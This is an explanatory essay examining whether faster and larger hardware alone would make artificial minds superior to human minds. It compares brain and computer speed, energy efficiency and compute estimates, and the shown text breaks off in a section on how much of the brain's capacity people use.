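# Would better hardware alone make artificial minds superior to human minds?

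## What does the hardware argument claim?

According to the hardware argument, artificial minds must surpass human minds simply because computers can run faster than brains and can grow far larger than anything that fits inside a skull. Part of its appeal is that, if it holds, we can know that machines will end up with better minds without knowing how a mind works.

### Hardware, algorithms, knowledge and compute

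The hardware argument needs to distinguish hardware, algorithms, knowledge and compute, and a phone that plans a drive across a city has all four. Its chip and memory are *hardware*. The procedure it uses to compare routes is an *algorithm*. The map, with its one-way streets and speed limits, is *knowledge*. The calculation it does to find a route is *compute*, which engineers usually count in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. A faster chip finds the same route sooner, but it doesn't correct a map that still shows a demolished bridge. And if the algorithm checks every possible route one by one, no chip on sale will finish the search, because the number of routes multiplies with every junction.

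The brain's hardware includes neurons, the cells that do its signalling, and synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the human brain has about 100 billion neurons, with about 5,000 synapses each. The signal is a brief electrical pulse called a spike, and much of learning consists of changes in how strongly particular synapses respond to spikes.

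Most current AI systems are neural networks, which loosely imitate this arrangement in software. A network's parameters are adjustable numbers, each roughly comparable to a synapse. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters using a large body of data until the network performs well. During inference, the trained network answers a question or carries out a task. Making the network takes training compute, and each use of it takes inference compute.

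### The argument and its sources

Stated in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Computers can outdo brains in speed and in size.
2. A mind can run on a computer.
3. The same mind with more speed or more size is a better mind.
4. Therefore artificial minds will be superior to human minds.

Premise 1 depends on how computer hardware compares with a human brain. Premise 3 depends on whether the same mind would be better if it ran faster, and whether larger brains and larger networks make better minds. Premise 3 is also weaker if brains leave much of their capacity unused, because then they don't lack capacity. The conclusion compares machines with people, so it fails if people could gain the same hardware advantages. The conclusion also says that superior artificial minds will exist, while the premises show at most that they can. Someone still has to build one, and hardware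 may or may not be the obstacle.

Bostrom's 1998 paper probably contains the purest statement of the argument. He wrote that human-level AIs would keep getting smarter as processors got faster, even if all software development stopped and the AIs learned no new skills. Doubling the speed would make an AI think twice as fast, and after a few more doublings it would have about the abilities of a human brain but run much faster. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), instead assumed that speed and intelligence are independent, so a gain in speed alone does not count as a gain in intelligence. Both would expect the same machine to do the same things, but they disagree about whether to call a faster machine smarter.

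Few writers have argued from hardware alone. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, came close in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, basing the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computers. But he did not think speed was the interesting part.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, made hardware one of four kinds of advantage that a digital mind, meaning any mind that runs on a computer, might have over people:

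- Hardware advantages: faster thought, and more parallel power and memory.
- Self-improvement advantages: a mind with access to its own code could adopt better algorithms, design new mental modules for fields such as programming, or remove its own boredom.
- Co-operative advantages: copying, closer co-operation, better communication, and the transfer of skills from one mind to another.
- Human handicaps: biases and faulty shortcuts in reasoning, which a machine might lack.

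Better hardware strengthens several of these advantages, including the ability to make copies, which need machines to run on. But Sotala also pointed out that many of the advantages depend on minds being easy to understand and modify, and a faster chip does not make them so.

Sotala's hardware category contains two different things. Serial speed is how fast a machine completes steps that must happen in order. Parallel power is the number of steps it can take at once, and adding more of it is an inefficient way to gain speed. He cites Amdahl's law: if *n* processors can share a fraction *f* of a task, they finish it faster than a single processor by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). With *f* at 0.95 and a thousand processors, the factor is just under 20, because the other 5 percent of the work must still run in sequence. The extra processors might instead provide something like a larger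 working memory, with more trains of thought running side by side and more considerations weighed in each decision. So "speed or size" in the premises covers two separate claims, and one could be true without the other.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed five hardware advantages of digital minds over biological ones (the speed of components, the speed of communication between them, their number, storage, and reliability) and five software advantages (easy editing, copying, common goals, shared memories, and new modules and algorithms). AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Bostrom said the hardware advantages are the easiest to appreciate, and popular versions tend to start with them. For example, the first item listed in AISafety.info's introductory article *Human level is not the limit* is that a human head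 has to fit through the birth canal, while an AI could be the size of a warehouse.

Bostrom supported something like premise 3 by comparing humans with other apes. He argued that minor changes in brain volume and wiring had large consequences for what each species achieved, so the much greater changes possible in machines should have larger ones. But a brain's wiring helps determine how it learns, so wiring is partly a matter of algorithm and not hardware alone, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from brain volume.

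*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a more recent survey of the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, lists only advantages that grow with compute or better hardware. It concludes that the gap between AI systems and people widens as compute increases. It also acknowledges some disadvantages, chiefly that analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital.

### Can a mind run on a computer?

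Philosophers have mainly disputed premise 2. Chalmers defended the possibility of human-level AI by appealing to emulation, the close simulation of a brain's internal processes. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation that reproduces the brain's patterns of behaviour would be an AI.

Opponents have attacked each step. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that a computational machine could ever emulate human thought. John Searle and Ned Block were willing to grant that a machine could do this, but denied that it would therefore have a mind.

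Chalmers replied to Penrose that even if the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, engineers could build artificial systems that use the same processes. Artificial minds would then still be possible, but the hardware argument would be weaker. A mind that needed special quantum components could not simply move to the fastest ordinary chips, and we could infer little about it from the speed of those chips.

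He answered Searle and Block by stipulating that, for this argument, behaviour is the measure of intelligence. A system that produces apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not anything goes on inside it. Behaviour seems the right standard for a question about superiority, and by that standard premise 2 looks much better supported than it did in 2010. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay by Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes models that make progress on unsolved mathematical problems and do almost all the coding for some very strong engineers.

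Whether such systems could have experiences is a separate question, since a machine could outperform people at every intellectual task without anyone having answered it. In the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), most participants thought that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle, though one objection was that experience may require a biological substrate.

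### Three readings of "superior"

An artificial mind could be superior by doing the same tasks faster, such as finishing in a minute a program that takes a person a day. It could also be superior by doing things that no human can do in a lifetime, or by understanding things that no human could understand, even with unlimited time and teaching.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that existing transistors could support human-style thought at 10,000 times human speed. At that speed, a machine could do a thousand years of thinking in about 37 days, far more than a human can do in a whole career. The supplement adds that people must first figure out how to get computers to do the right sort of computation.

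It is much less clear that speed leads to understanding beyond human reach. If a person could not grasp a theory in a thousand years, the same mind sped up to do that thinking in 37 days would presumably fail too. The physicist David Deutsch holds that people are *universal explainers*, minds that can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. If so, a machine could not understand anything that is in principle beyond people.

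Bostrom's 2014 book divides superintelligence into three kinds, a division now standard in the field. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent, according to the EA Forum's entry on the term. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, illustrates the different kinds of improvement with a baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones.

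Better hardware most directly increases a mind's speed, through faster chips, and the number of copies that can run, through additional chips. It improves the quality of a mind only if size alone improves thought, or if a fast mind spends its time designing a better one. Bostrom allowed for the latter, and thought each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so that they differ only in what they can do directly. But in that case the better mind comes from research, and the hardware provides time for that research.

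The reading guide describes quality superintelligence as doing intellectual tasks that humans can't do *in practice*. That practical limit might come from a small working memory or a short life, so a mind could qualify without understanding anything that humans never could. Vinge drew a sharper distinction between "weak superhumanity", which is fast thinking, and "strong superhumanity", which he found hard to describe. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever arrive at human insight.

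People who forecast the effects of AI tend to combine all of these. Amodei's "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, runs in millions of copies, and works at 10 to 100 times human speed, though the response time of the physical world may slow it down. Hardware can supply the copies and the speed, but the Nobel-level quality is assumed in the definition, and its source still has to be explained.

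### Was hardware what was missing?

The argument so far applies to a mind that already works. Better hardware could help such a mind enormously even if a lack of hardware wasn't what kept engineers from building one, just as a faster chip helps a phone find routes only if the phone has a good map. A *bottleneck* is the input whose shortage limits the result, so that adding more of the other inputs helps little. The bottleneck question is whether general intelligence has been held back by a shortage of compute, knowledge or algorithms.

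Vinge and Bostrom both thought human-level AI depended heavily on hardware. Vinge thought it was probably foolish to expect it before computers were as powerful as a brain. Most participants at a 1992 workshop he described expected computers to reach that point in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believe and that computers might be ten orders of magnitude short. Bostrom blamed weak hardware for AI's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers' machines had about the computing power of an insect and, he said, achieved approximately insect-level intelligence. He thought that, besides powerful hardware, an artificial brain would need the right learning rules, a suitable initial architecture and a rich supply of sensory input.

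In his paper, he gave a rough test of the idea by estimating that human-level intelligence requires between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. In a postscript of October 2005, he reported that the fastest supercomputer had reached 2.6 × 10^14 and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. This is only weak evidence against a hardware bottleneck, because the upper estimate was still almost 400 times higher than that speed, and he had expected leading AI laboratories to get such hardware up to ten years after the owners of the best supercomputers.

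Later writers drew the opposite conclusion, that hardware was not the main obstacle. A reply to Chalmers on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) argued that some machines already had far more computing power than human minds but were nowhere near intelligent, so the problem "is not computing power or speed". That inference was too quick by Bostrom's estimates, which left it far from clear that any machine had greatly exceeded a brain. Chalmers himself also concluded from the history of the field that software was the biggest bottleneck, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Sotala cited a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Production planning is a long way from general intelligence, but the example shows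 that progress that seems to come from faster computers can come mostly from better methods.

Whether algorithms or compute are the bottleneck also affects how much spare hardware the first artificial minds would have. If algorithms are the bottleneck, computers keep improving while the software lags, so the first program that works has far more hardware than it needs. Sotala discusses this as *hardware overhang*. Vinge expected something similar because he thought the software would take many false starts. If compute is the bottleneck, the first mind could still begin with plenty of hardware, rather than machines that can barely run it, because training a modern model takes far more compute than running one copy. The machines that trained it can run a great many copies as soon as it is finished, which is where Amodei's millions come from.

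## How does computer hardware compare with a human brain?

### Component by component

Computer components outperform their counterparts in the brain on almost every measure except power use. Most of the figures in this table come from Bostrom's 2014 list of machine advantages, which AI Impacts reprints. The data-centre figure is the latest estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and the machines that run them.

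| Property | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | About 200 spikes per second at most | About 2 billion cycles per second |
| Signal speed | Up to 120 metres per second | Up to 300 million metres per second |
| Largest size that allows a 10-millisecond round trip | 0.11 cubic metres | About the size of a dwarf planet |
| Working memory | Four or five chunks of information | Grows with the hardware |
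| Copying | Slow, and a child starts with none of its parents' memories | As many exact copies as the hardware can hold |
| Power | About 20 watts | About 1.2 billion watts for the largest AI data centre |

The first two rows give Bostrom's ratios. Two billion cycles per second divided by 200 spikes per second is ten million, and the speed of light divided by 120 metres per second is 2.5 million. Neither ratio compares thinking speeds, because a brain makes up for slow parts by using very many at once. It has roughly 5 × 10^14 synapses. If each received one spike per second, the brain would process 250,000 times as many events as a processor that completes one operation per cycle. Computer chips also work in parallel, so a fair comparison has to count all the events in both the brain and the computer.

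A spike also differs from a machine operation. A processor might add two numbers in one cycle. A spike that reaches a synapse changes the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the connection and on other recent signals. A computer might need one operation or a hundred to reproduce the part of that effect that matters.

Bostrom pointed out that because neurons switch slowly, anything a brain does in under a second cannot use much more than a hundred steps in sequence. A brain can recognise a face within that limit because millions of neurons can work on different parts of the image at once. Long chains of arithmetic take too many sequential steps, since each step needs the result of the one before, and a pocket calculator outperforms any person at them. Bostrom thought that a mind combining the brain's parallel pattern-matching with a fast sequential processor would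 do many mental tasks far more efficiently.

Signal speed limits how large a brain can be. At 120 metres per second, a signal covers 60 centimetres in 5 milliseconds, so a brain must fit inside a sphere 60 centimetres across if any two parts are to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds. Such a sphere has about 80 times the volume of a human brain. The size of the skull and the energy that a body can supply limit our brains more tightly than signal delay does. Smaller neurons would get round both of these limits, but axons, the long fibres that carry spikes away from a neuron, may already be at or close to their physical limit, according to Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better*.

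Memory is harder to compare. A chunk in working memory can be as rich as a familiar chess opening, so no number of bytes corresponds to it, and Bostrom warned against comparing the two. He still expected digital minds to have larger working memories, and thought this might let them grasp at once relationships that people have to work through step by step. For long-term memory, he cited an estimate of about a billion bits in an adult brain, roughly a hundredth of what a cheap smartphone holds, but added that it is unclear whether people ever fill their long-term memory.

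### Would a digital brain think 10,000 times faster?

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* derives its factor of 10,000 from the difference in switching speed, after allowing for the complexity of a spike. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, a difference of a factor of at least ten million. If a computer needs a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one spike, that factor falls to 10,000.

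A thousand operations is a generous allowance for the passage of a spike. It would be enough even if hundreds of transistors represented the state of one neuron and had to change a thousand times as the spike travels, with each change depending on the last. But it does not cover the earlier step, in which the neuron combines its inputs and either fires or stays silent. The supplement leaves this calculation out, commenting that it would be surprising if it took well over a thousand further steps in series. Another thousand steps would cut the machine's speed advantage to a factor of 5,000, and even 100,000 more would leave it about a hundred times faster than a person.

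The assumption about the machine itself is weaker. At hundreds of transistors per neuron, 100 billion neurons would need tens of trillions of transistors, not counting circuitry for the synapses. Every neuron would need its own circuit for them all to switch at full speed. In the simplest version, the rules that decide which neurons fire next are part of the wiring, and according to the supplement, such a brain could not learn. A machine that learns has to store hundreds of trillions of connection strengths and keep changing them, and fetching a number from memory takes far longer than switching a transistor.

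Most AI chips today are GPUs, which do many calculations in parallel but have to move a network's parameters from memory to the separate circuits that do the arithmetic. A synapse both stores a connection strength and applies it, so the brain does not have to move it. Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) and the discussion under it that a single GPU has about the same nominal FLOP/s as a brain, but has about a thousand times less memory and delivers data from that memory about a thousand times more slowly.

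Cannell estimates that holding one brain-sized network takes about a thousand GPUs. Together they have far more arithmetic capacity than one copy of the network needs, and the efficient way to use it is to apply each parameter they fetch to many copies at once. A thousand GPUs would therefore run a thousand copies of the same mind, each at about human speed. A million GPUs would run a million copies, but he argues that none would think any faster, despite the hardware's faster clock speed.

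His limit applies to machines built like GPUs, while the factor of 10,000 describes what transistors could do in a machine that nobody has designed, so the two are compatible. The 10,000 is decent evidence that physics permits very fast minds. It is a poor guide to how fast a brain-sized mind would run on the chips now on sale. (Language models do write faster than people, but they are much smaller than a brain.)

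### Is the brain near the limits of efficiency?

Power use is the only measure in the table on which the brain clearly has the advantage, and researchers disagree about how much better any machine could do. The disagreement starts from Landauer's principle, a result in physics that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. Ordinary computers erase bits constantly. For example, a computer that adds two numbers and discards the originals has lost information and must release heat as a result.

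Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimated in 2021 that the brain uses roughly 500,000 times the minimum energy that physics requires for its computation at body temperature. He attributed this to the thousands of ions a neuron has to pump in and out of each stretch of its fibres before it can fire again. He concluded that engineers could in principle build a mind that computes much more efficiently than a brain.

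Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, answered that Yudkowsky had misunderstood how the limit applies. He made three main points:

- A bit that has to be reliable needs about 1 electronvolt, some fifty times Landauer's minimum.
- A synapse does more than flip a switch. It multiplies a signal by a connection strength and adds the result to a running total, and it does so in analogue form, using many charged particles to represent one value. Cannell put the cost of an operation with the precision of an 8-bit multiplication at about 6,000 electronvolts.
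- Signals lose energy in the wiring, in chips and brains alike.

With all this included, he thought, the brain is close to the best that is possible.

A blogger called DaemonicSigil disputed each point in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). A machine can recover most of the energy that represents a reliable bit, so only Landauer's minimum has to turn into heat. No law of physics requires analogue multiplication, and the minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is below 0.32 electronvolts, almost 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Wires without resistance already exist, though they need cooling with liquid nitrogen.

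Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy of every bit they erase, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. Machines that recover this energy may never be practical, and hardly anyone is working on them. Limited to conventional computers, his claim is about engineering and could well be right for the next decade or two. It no longer contradicts Yudkowsky's conclusion about what is possible in principle.

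Physicists who spoke to the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy also had different views of the brain's energy efficiency. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. He noted that the nerves carrying a simple signal, such as one to kick the leg, use far more energy than the information in the signal requires. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert presumed that evolution had highly optimised the brain for efficiency, because the brain needs so much energy. Both could be right, since evolution may have made the brain very efficient for something built from cells and ions, but still far from Landauer's limit.

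The dispute over efficiency matters less to the hardware argument than its intensity suggests, because a less efficient machine can still be more powerful. One critic of Cannell compared brains to birds, which fly more miles per calorie than a jet but cannot match its speed or carry its passengers. Another, Oliver Habryka, said that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Cannell estimated that a brain-sized network on GPUs would use about a kilowatt per copy, a hundred times as much as a brain, but said this would not matter much because human workers cost tens of thousands of times more than the energy they use. He was mainly arguing against the idea that an AI could suddenly become vastly more efficient on the hardware it already has. Efficiency is relevant to that question and to how many artificial minds the world could afford to run.

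### How much compute is a brain worth?

Because component speeds are a poor guide to the brain's total computing power, several researchers have tried to estimate that total directly. The most thorough attempt is probably *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for Open Philanthropy, consulted more than thirty experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task that a brain can perform, given the right software.

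He was careful not to call this the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), his summary of the work, he compared the problem to building a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is steel. You can work out how many bricks would be enough to do the job of the steel, but a better design might need far fewer. He used four methods to make his estimate.

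**The mechanistic method** adds up the calculation needed to imitate the brain's signalling. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith thought the most plausible average firing rate was between 0.1 and 1 spike per second, a low figure because most neurons are quiet at any one moment. Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives between 10^13 and 10^15 arrivals of a spike at a synapse each second. A simple model of one arrival takes about 1 FLOP, and he allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. A calculation with values from inside these ranges looks like this:

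10^14 synapses × 1 spike per second × 10 FLOP per spike = 10^15 FLOP/s

The full ranges give 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He also budgeted between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for determining when it fires, which for 10^11 neurons again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Learning was a significant source of uncertainty, but he thought it would probably fit within the same range, partly because many of the changes are slow. He also thought chemical signals, electric fields and non-neuronal cells were unlikely to add much, even though they may matter to how a brain works, because most are slower, less precise or rarer than ordinary spikes.

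The total could still be wrong by a lot. Some researchers have trained deep neural networks to imitate a single neuron, and if a brain model needed that much detail, the figure for the whole brain would be about 10^21. But many neurons are noisy or redundant, so modeling every synapse may be unnecessary. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower numbers more convincing.

**The functional method** takes the computation needed to do the job of one part of the brain, where computers can already do that job, and scales it up to the whole brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He judged that a computer needs about 10^9 calculations per second to detect edges and motion as the retina does. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one counts mass, neurons, synapses or energy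 use, so his figure implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, since it can also anticipate motion, adapt to changes in lighting and signal when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. These networks may use more computation than necessary, and Carlsmith gave them little weight.

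He also made an estimate from the visual cortex, using a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. The network needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten images a second. To scale this up, he had to guess how much of the visual cortex does similar work and how much more compute a network would need to match people fully. His middle guesses were 1 percent and a factor of 100, which give 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He described the guesses as "very made-up", and the result is little more reliable than the guesses.

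**The limit method** uses Landauer's principle to estimate an upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. At the brain's 20 watts, a perfectly efficient computer could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each FLOP erased one bit, that would also be its maximum in FLOP/s, but a more realistic count of the bits erased per operation lowers the maximum to 10^21 or even 10^19. The limit is not certain, because brains may not erase bits as computers do when they calculate. Still, most of the evidence suggests that the true requirement is far below it. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that using the principle this way is a bit like using the world's population to limit the number of fraudulent votes in an American election, but he found it a useful answer to people who say we have no idea how much the brain computes.

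**The communication method** measures how fast information moves. In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (2015), Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, proposed measuring brains in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a supercomputer benchmark that counts how many links a machine can follow each second as it searches a large network of points. She treated each synapse as a link and each spike through it as one traversal. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the brain performs 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The best supercomputer of the time reached 0.23 × 10^14 TEPS, so the brain was somewhere between roughly equal to it and thirty times better.

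Supercomputers of that period had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, a ratio that puts the brain at 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This estimate is less independent of the mechanistic method than it looks, because it also multiplies synapses by firing rate. It then applies a ratio that reflects how engineers happened to design eight supercomputers. Carlsmith also reported a rough comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thought the brain's communication capacity was no better than that of a V100, a $10,000 chip. That would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

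Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and less than 10 percent likely that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He warned that he was not a neuroscientist, that experts disagree, and that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

His central figure is a hundred times lower than the upper estimate in Bostrom's 1998 paper, mostly because Bostrom assumed a higher firing rate. Bostrom multiplied 5 × 10^14 synapses by 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which gives 2.5 × 10^17. With one signal per second, the same calculation gives 2.5 × 10^15. Bostrom suspected that his inputs were too high. His lower estimate, 10^14, was Moravec's figure for the whole brain.

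Anders Sandberg and Bostrom later made much higher estimates, but these were for emulating a brain at a chosen level of detail, whether or not that detail affects what the brain can do. A high emulation figure is therefore no evidence that a human-level AI needs that much compute. Grace calculated when brain-level hardware would cost $100 an hour under each estimate. The date was before 2015 using Moravec's estimate, about 2019 using the futurist Ray Kurzweil's, and between 2022 and 2029 using the TEPS estimate. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates gave dates ranging from roughly the same period to about thirty years later.

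### A lifetime of compute

A brain learns as it runs, so one can treat a human upbringing and early career as one long training run. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, would perform 10^24 FLOP. The low and high ends of Carlsmith's main range would give 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. Cannell estimates thirty years of human learning at between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP.

AI developers passed 10^24 FLOP in training a model sometime between 2017 and 2023. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* lists AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that DeepMind published in 2017, as the first models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, as the first at the scale of 10^25. By Epoch AI's count, Grok 3 passed 10^26 in February 2025.

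The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is as much computation as a brain does in 500 human lifetimes at Carlsmith's central figure, or in five at the top of his main range. Companies now publish less about their models, so the largest run may well be bigger. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, unofficially estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for one of the leading models of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. A lifetime of brain activity exceeds these training runs only on the extreme estimates. If a brain needed 10^21 FLOP/s, a lifetime would come to 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times as much as Grok 4's training run.

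The machines have grown just as quickly. Epoch AI measures them in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. In August 2024 the largest site on its list had the computing power of 80,000 H100s. By the end of November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, with 1,475,000. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, written in August when the site was smaller, equates one H100-equivalent to about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, counting 8-bit operations, which are less precise than the usual kind. So one such chip already exceeds Carlsmith's central figure for a brain. The whole site performs about 2.9 × 10^21 operations per second, and would perform the 10^24 operations of a human lifetime in under six minutes.

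No real training run goes that fast, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* also notes that a data centre may work on several models at once, and that about one in five of its power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. The gap is so large that neither caveat makes much difference.

A rough calculation from the same figures shows that the dispute over efficiency depends on how much the brain computes, which is uncertain. Colossus 2 uses about as much power as 62 million brains. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, Colossus 2 does the calculation of about 3 million brains, so the brain is about twenty times more efficient. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the brain would be about 2,000 times more efficient, while at 10^13 the data centre would be about five times more efficient than the brain.

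These totals make the first premise of the hardware argument very hard to deny with respect to size. They also rule out one simple explanation for what AI systems still do badly, that nobody has yet used as much computation to train a machine as a brain performs while growing up. Researchers have based forecasts of AI on figures like these.

Matching the brain's compute is not enough to match the brain, however, because FLOP/s doesn't measure memory or communication, and either can limit a machine. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store its synapses, so his program had to rebuild the brain's anatomy at every time step. This part of the gap may be closing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new index of AI chips that accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents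 grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

A developer can also divide 10^24 FLOP differently between the size of a network and the amount of data it trains on. Cannell estimated that a person thinks at about ten tokens (short words or parts of words) per second, or about 10 billion in a lifetime. GPT-3 trained on about fifty times as many tokens and GPT-4 on perhaps a thousand times as many, with networks far smaller than a brain. He thought this was why GPT-4 knew more than any person but lacked much of a human expert's ability to reason about something new. The lifetime figure also leaves out the initial structure that, as Bostrom noted, genes give the brain before it learns anything. Nobody knows how much of that structure a machine would have to copy or rediscover.

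The record of large models fits this. Grok 4 learned from more data in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, than any model before it. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some people in the industry suspected that its developer lacked its rivals' better algorithms. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its general index of capabilities, on samples of its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, although models of this generation have almost certainly used far more compute than a human brain does in a lifetime and outdo most people at a great many tasks.

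## How much of its capacity does a human brain use?

More capacity is less of an advantage if brains don't fully use what they already have. David Deutsch, who holds that people are universal explainers, guessed in Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch* that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. An ape has far less memory space than a person and lacks our specialised modules, but he thought this wouldn't matter much because we don't use either "to the full" anyway. For example, he said he knew how to play the piano and drive a car but was using neither skill in the conversation.

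Whether he is right depends on what it means to use a brain. A person might use all of its tissue over a day while only a few neurons fire at any moment. The senses might take in far more information than affects behaviour, and the synapses might be able to store far more than anyone learns. Some people live with a large part of the brain missing, which suggests that they can do without it. These claims are separate, and the evidence supports some much better than others.

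### Does any of the brain sit idle?

The popular belief that people use only 10 percent of their brains is false. The McGovern Institute's *Do we only use 10 percent of our brain?* traces it to the psychologist William James, who wrote in 1907 that people use only a small part of their mental and physical resources. He meant human potential in general, not brain tissue. Another likely source is the term "silent cortex". According to Discover's *10% Myth, 1% Fact?*, scientists gave this name to the 90 percent of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, that stayed quiet during tasks such as walking and smelling. The same regions become active when a person makes a decision or recalls a memory.

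Famous injuries also helped spread the myth. Phineas Gage survived an iron rod through the front of his head in 1848, and some scientists concluded from cases like his that much of the brain must be inactive. But if nine tenths of the brain did nothing, most strokes would do no harm, and even a small stroke in the visual cortex can blind a person in part of the visual field.

Recordings and scans show that every part of a healthy brain is active at some time during the day, as Nautilus' *Here's Why Your Brain Seems Mostly Dormant* (2015) explains. The whole brain also stays active during sleep. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 percent of its energy, so it is unlikely to have evolved with most of its capacity unused.

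This evidence rules out idle regions, but it doesn't show that the active regions are working at full capacity, since a region could use energy while doing little. To find out whether they are, we need to know what individual neurons are doing.

### How many neurons can fire at once?

To pump charged atoms back across its membrane after each spike, a neuron uses molecules of a fuel called ATP. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, used this cost to calculate how much activity the human cortex can afford:

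1. The cortex weighs about 475 grams and consumes enough glucose to make 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP per minute.
2. About half of this, 1.7 × 10^21, goes on pumping charged atoms.
3. Most of the pumping merely keeps resting cells charged and ready. That takes 1.3 × 10^21 molecules and leaves 3.9 × 10^20 for spikes.
4. Recovering from one spike takes about 2.2 × 10^9 molecules, largely because the spike affects thousands of synapses.
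5. The cortex has about 1.9 × 10^10 neurons.

Dividing the energy available per second by the cost of one spike in every neuron gives the average firing rate:

3.9 × 10^20 ÷ (60 × 2.2 × 10^9 × 1.9 × 10^10) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second

The cortex has enough energy for its average neuron to fire about once every six seconds. Lennie took ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 per second, as a strong signal. At that rate, only one neuron in 312, or about 0.3 percent, can signal strongly at once, even if all the others are silent.

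He also repeated the calculation with rather extreme assumptions that all reduced the energy needed per spike. The average rate rose to 0.94 spikes per second, which would allow about one neuron in 53, or 2 percent, to be active at once. The figure of 1 percent in popular accounts lies between his two answers. At an average of 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body.

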